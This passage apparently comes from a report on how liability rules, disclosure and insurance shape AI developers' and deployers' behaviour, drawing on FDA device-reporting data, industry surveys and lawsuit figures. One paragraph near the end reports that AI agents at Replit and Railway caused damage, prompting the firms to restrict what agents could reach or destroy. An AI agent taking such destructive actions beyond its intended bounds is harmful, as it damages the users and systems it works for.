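Courts can reduce this effect by treating a failure to test as careless in itself. But the claimant must then show what the missing test would have found, which is difficult without the developer's help. Strict liability removes the problem in this example, because the supplier pays 40 whether or not it knew of the danger and so benefits from finding out. The supplier would still have a reason to keep the result private if publishing it would help victims trace their losses to its agent.

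Medical devices provide some evidence about disclosure. For about 20 years, the US Food and Drug Administration let manufacturers of certain devices send reports of problems to a database that it kept from the public. The database eventually held 5.8 million reports on 102 types of device. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely and that hidden ones had no effect. This gave manufacturers a reason to hide reports, but they don't seem to have used the database mainly to conceal serious harm. The rules excluded deaths, and firms with more deaths and injuries sent fewer reports there. People in the industry said they liked the database because they could file reports in bulk.

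Ramakrishnan doesn't think courts or legislatures can fix the problem by adjusting liability rules. He wants a government body or neutral outside experts to have the power to make developers investigate and reduce the risks of their models. Such a body could also require the test with customers who never pay, which a developer facing a lawsuit might prefer not to run.

### What deployers have done so far

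There is little evidence about AI deployers themselves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had "intentionally slowed implementation" because they worried about errors and malfunctions. It also cites a finding that more than 90% want insurance designed for advanced AI. Both figures are second-hand, and the 90% figure favors the lead author's employer, which sells such insurance. Executives who worry about errors may be thinking of their own costs or reputation rather than legal damages.

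According to the same report, business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. Both figures can be true if spending would otherwise have grown even faster. Slowing down is a mild form of withdrawal and doesn't show that anyone changed an agent's design.

The cumulative number of US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to figures CSIS cites from Testudo, which sells AI insurance. The cases CSIS describes concern copyright and a teenager's suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. They give developers reasons to change their training data and their chatbots, but give a firm that runs a collections agent very little guidance on what goal to set for it.

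Replit and Railway made the clearest changes after agents caused damage, restricting what an agent could reach or destroy. Both acted far too quickly to have been responding to a court ruling. They were more likely responding to customers' anger, which pushed them towards the fix that was easiest to build and explain.

No published study appears to have observed liability or insurance premiums changing the goal a firm gives an AI agent. Recent legal changes could make such a study possible. Researchers could compare how many of firms' agents have a stopping point or a cap on effort before and after California's new rule or the European directive, or across states that approved AI exclusions at different times. They would need the agents' instructions, but the deployers and model hosts that hold them have little reason to share them.
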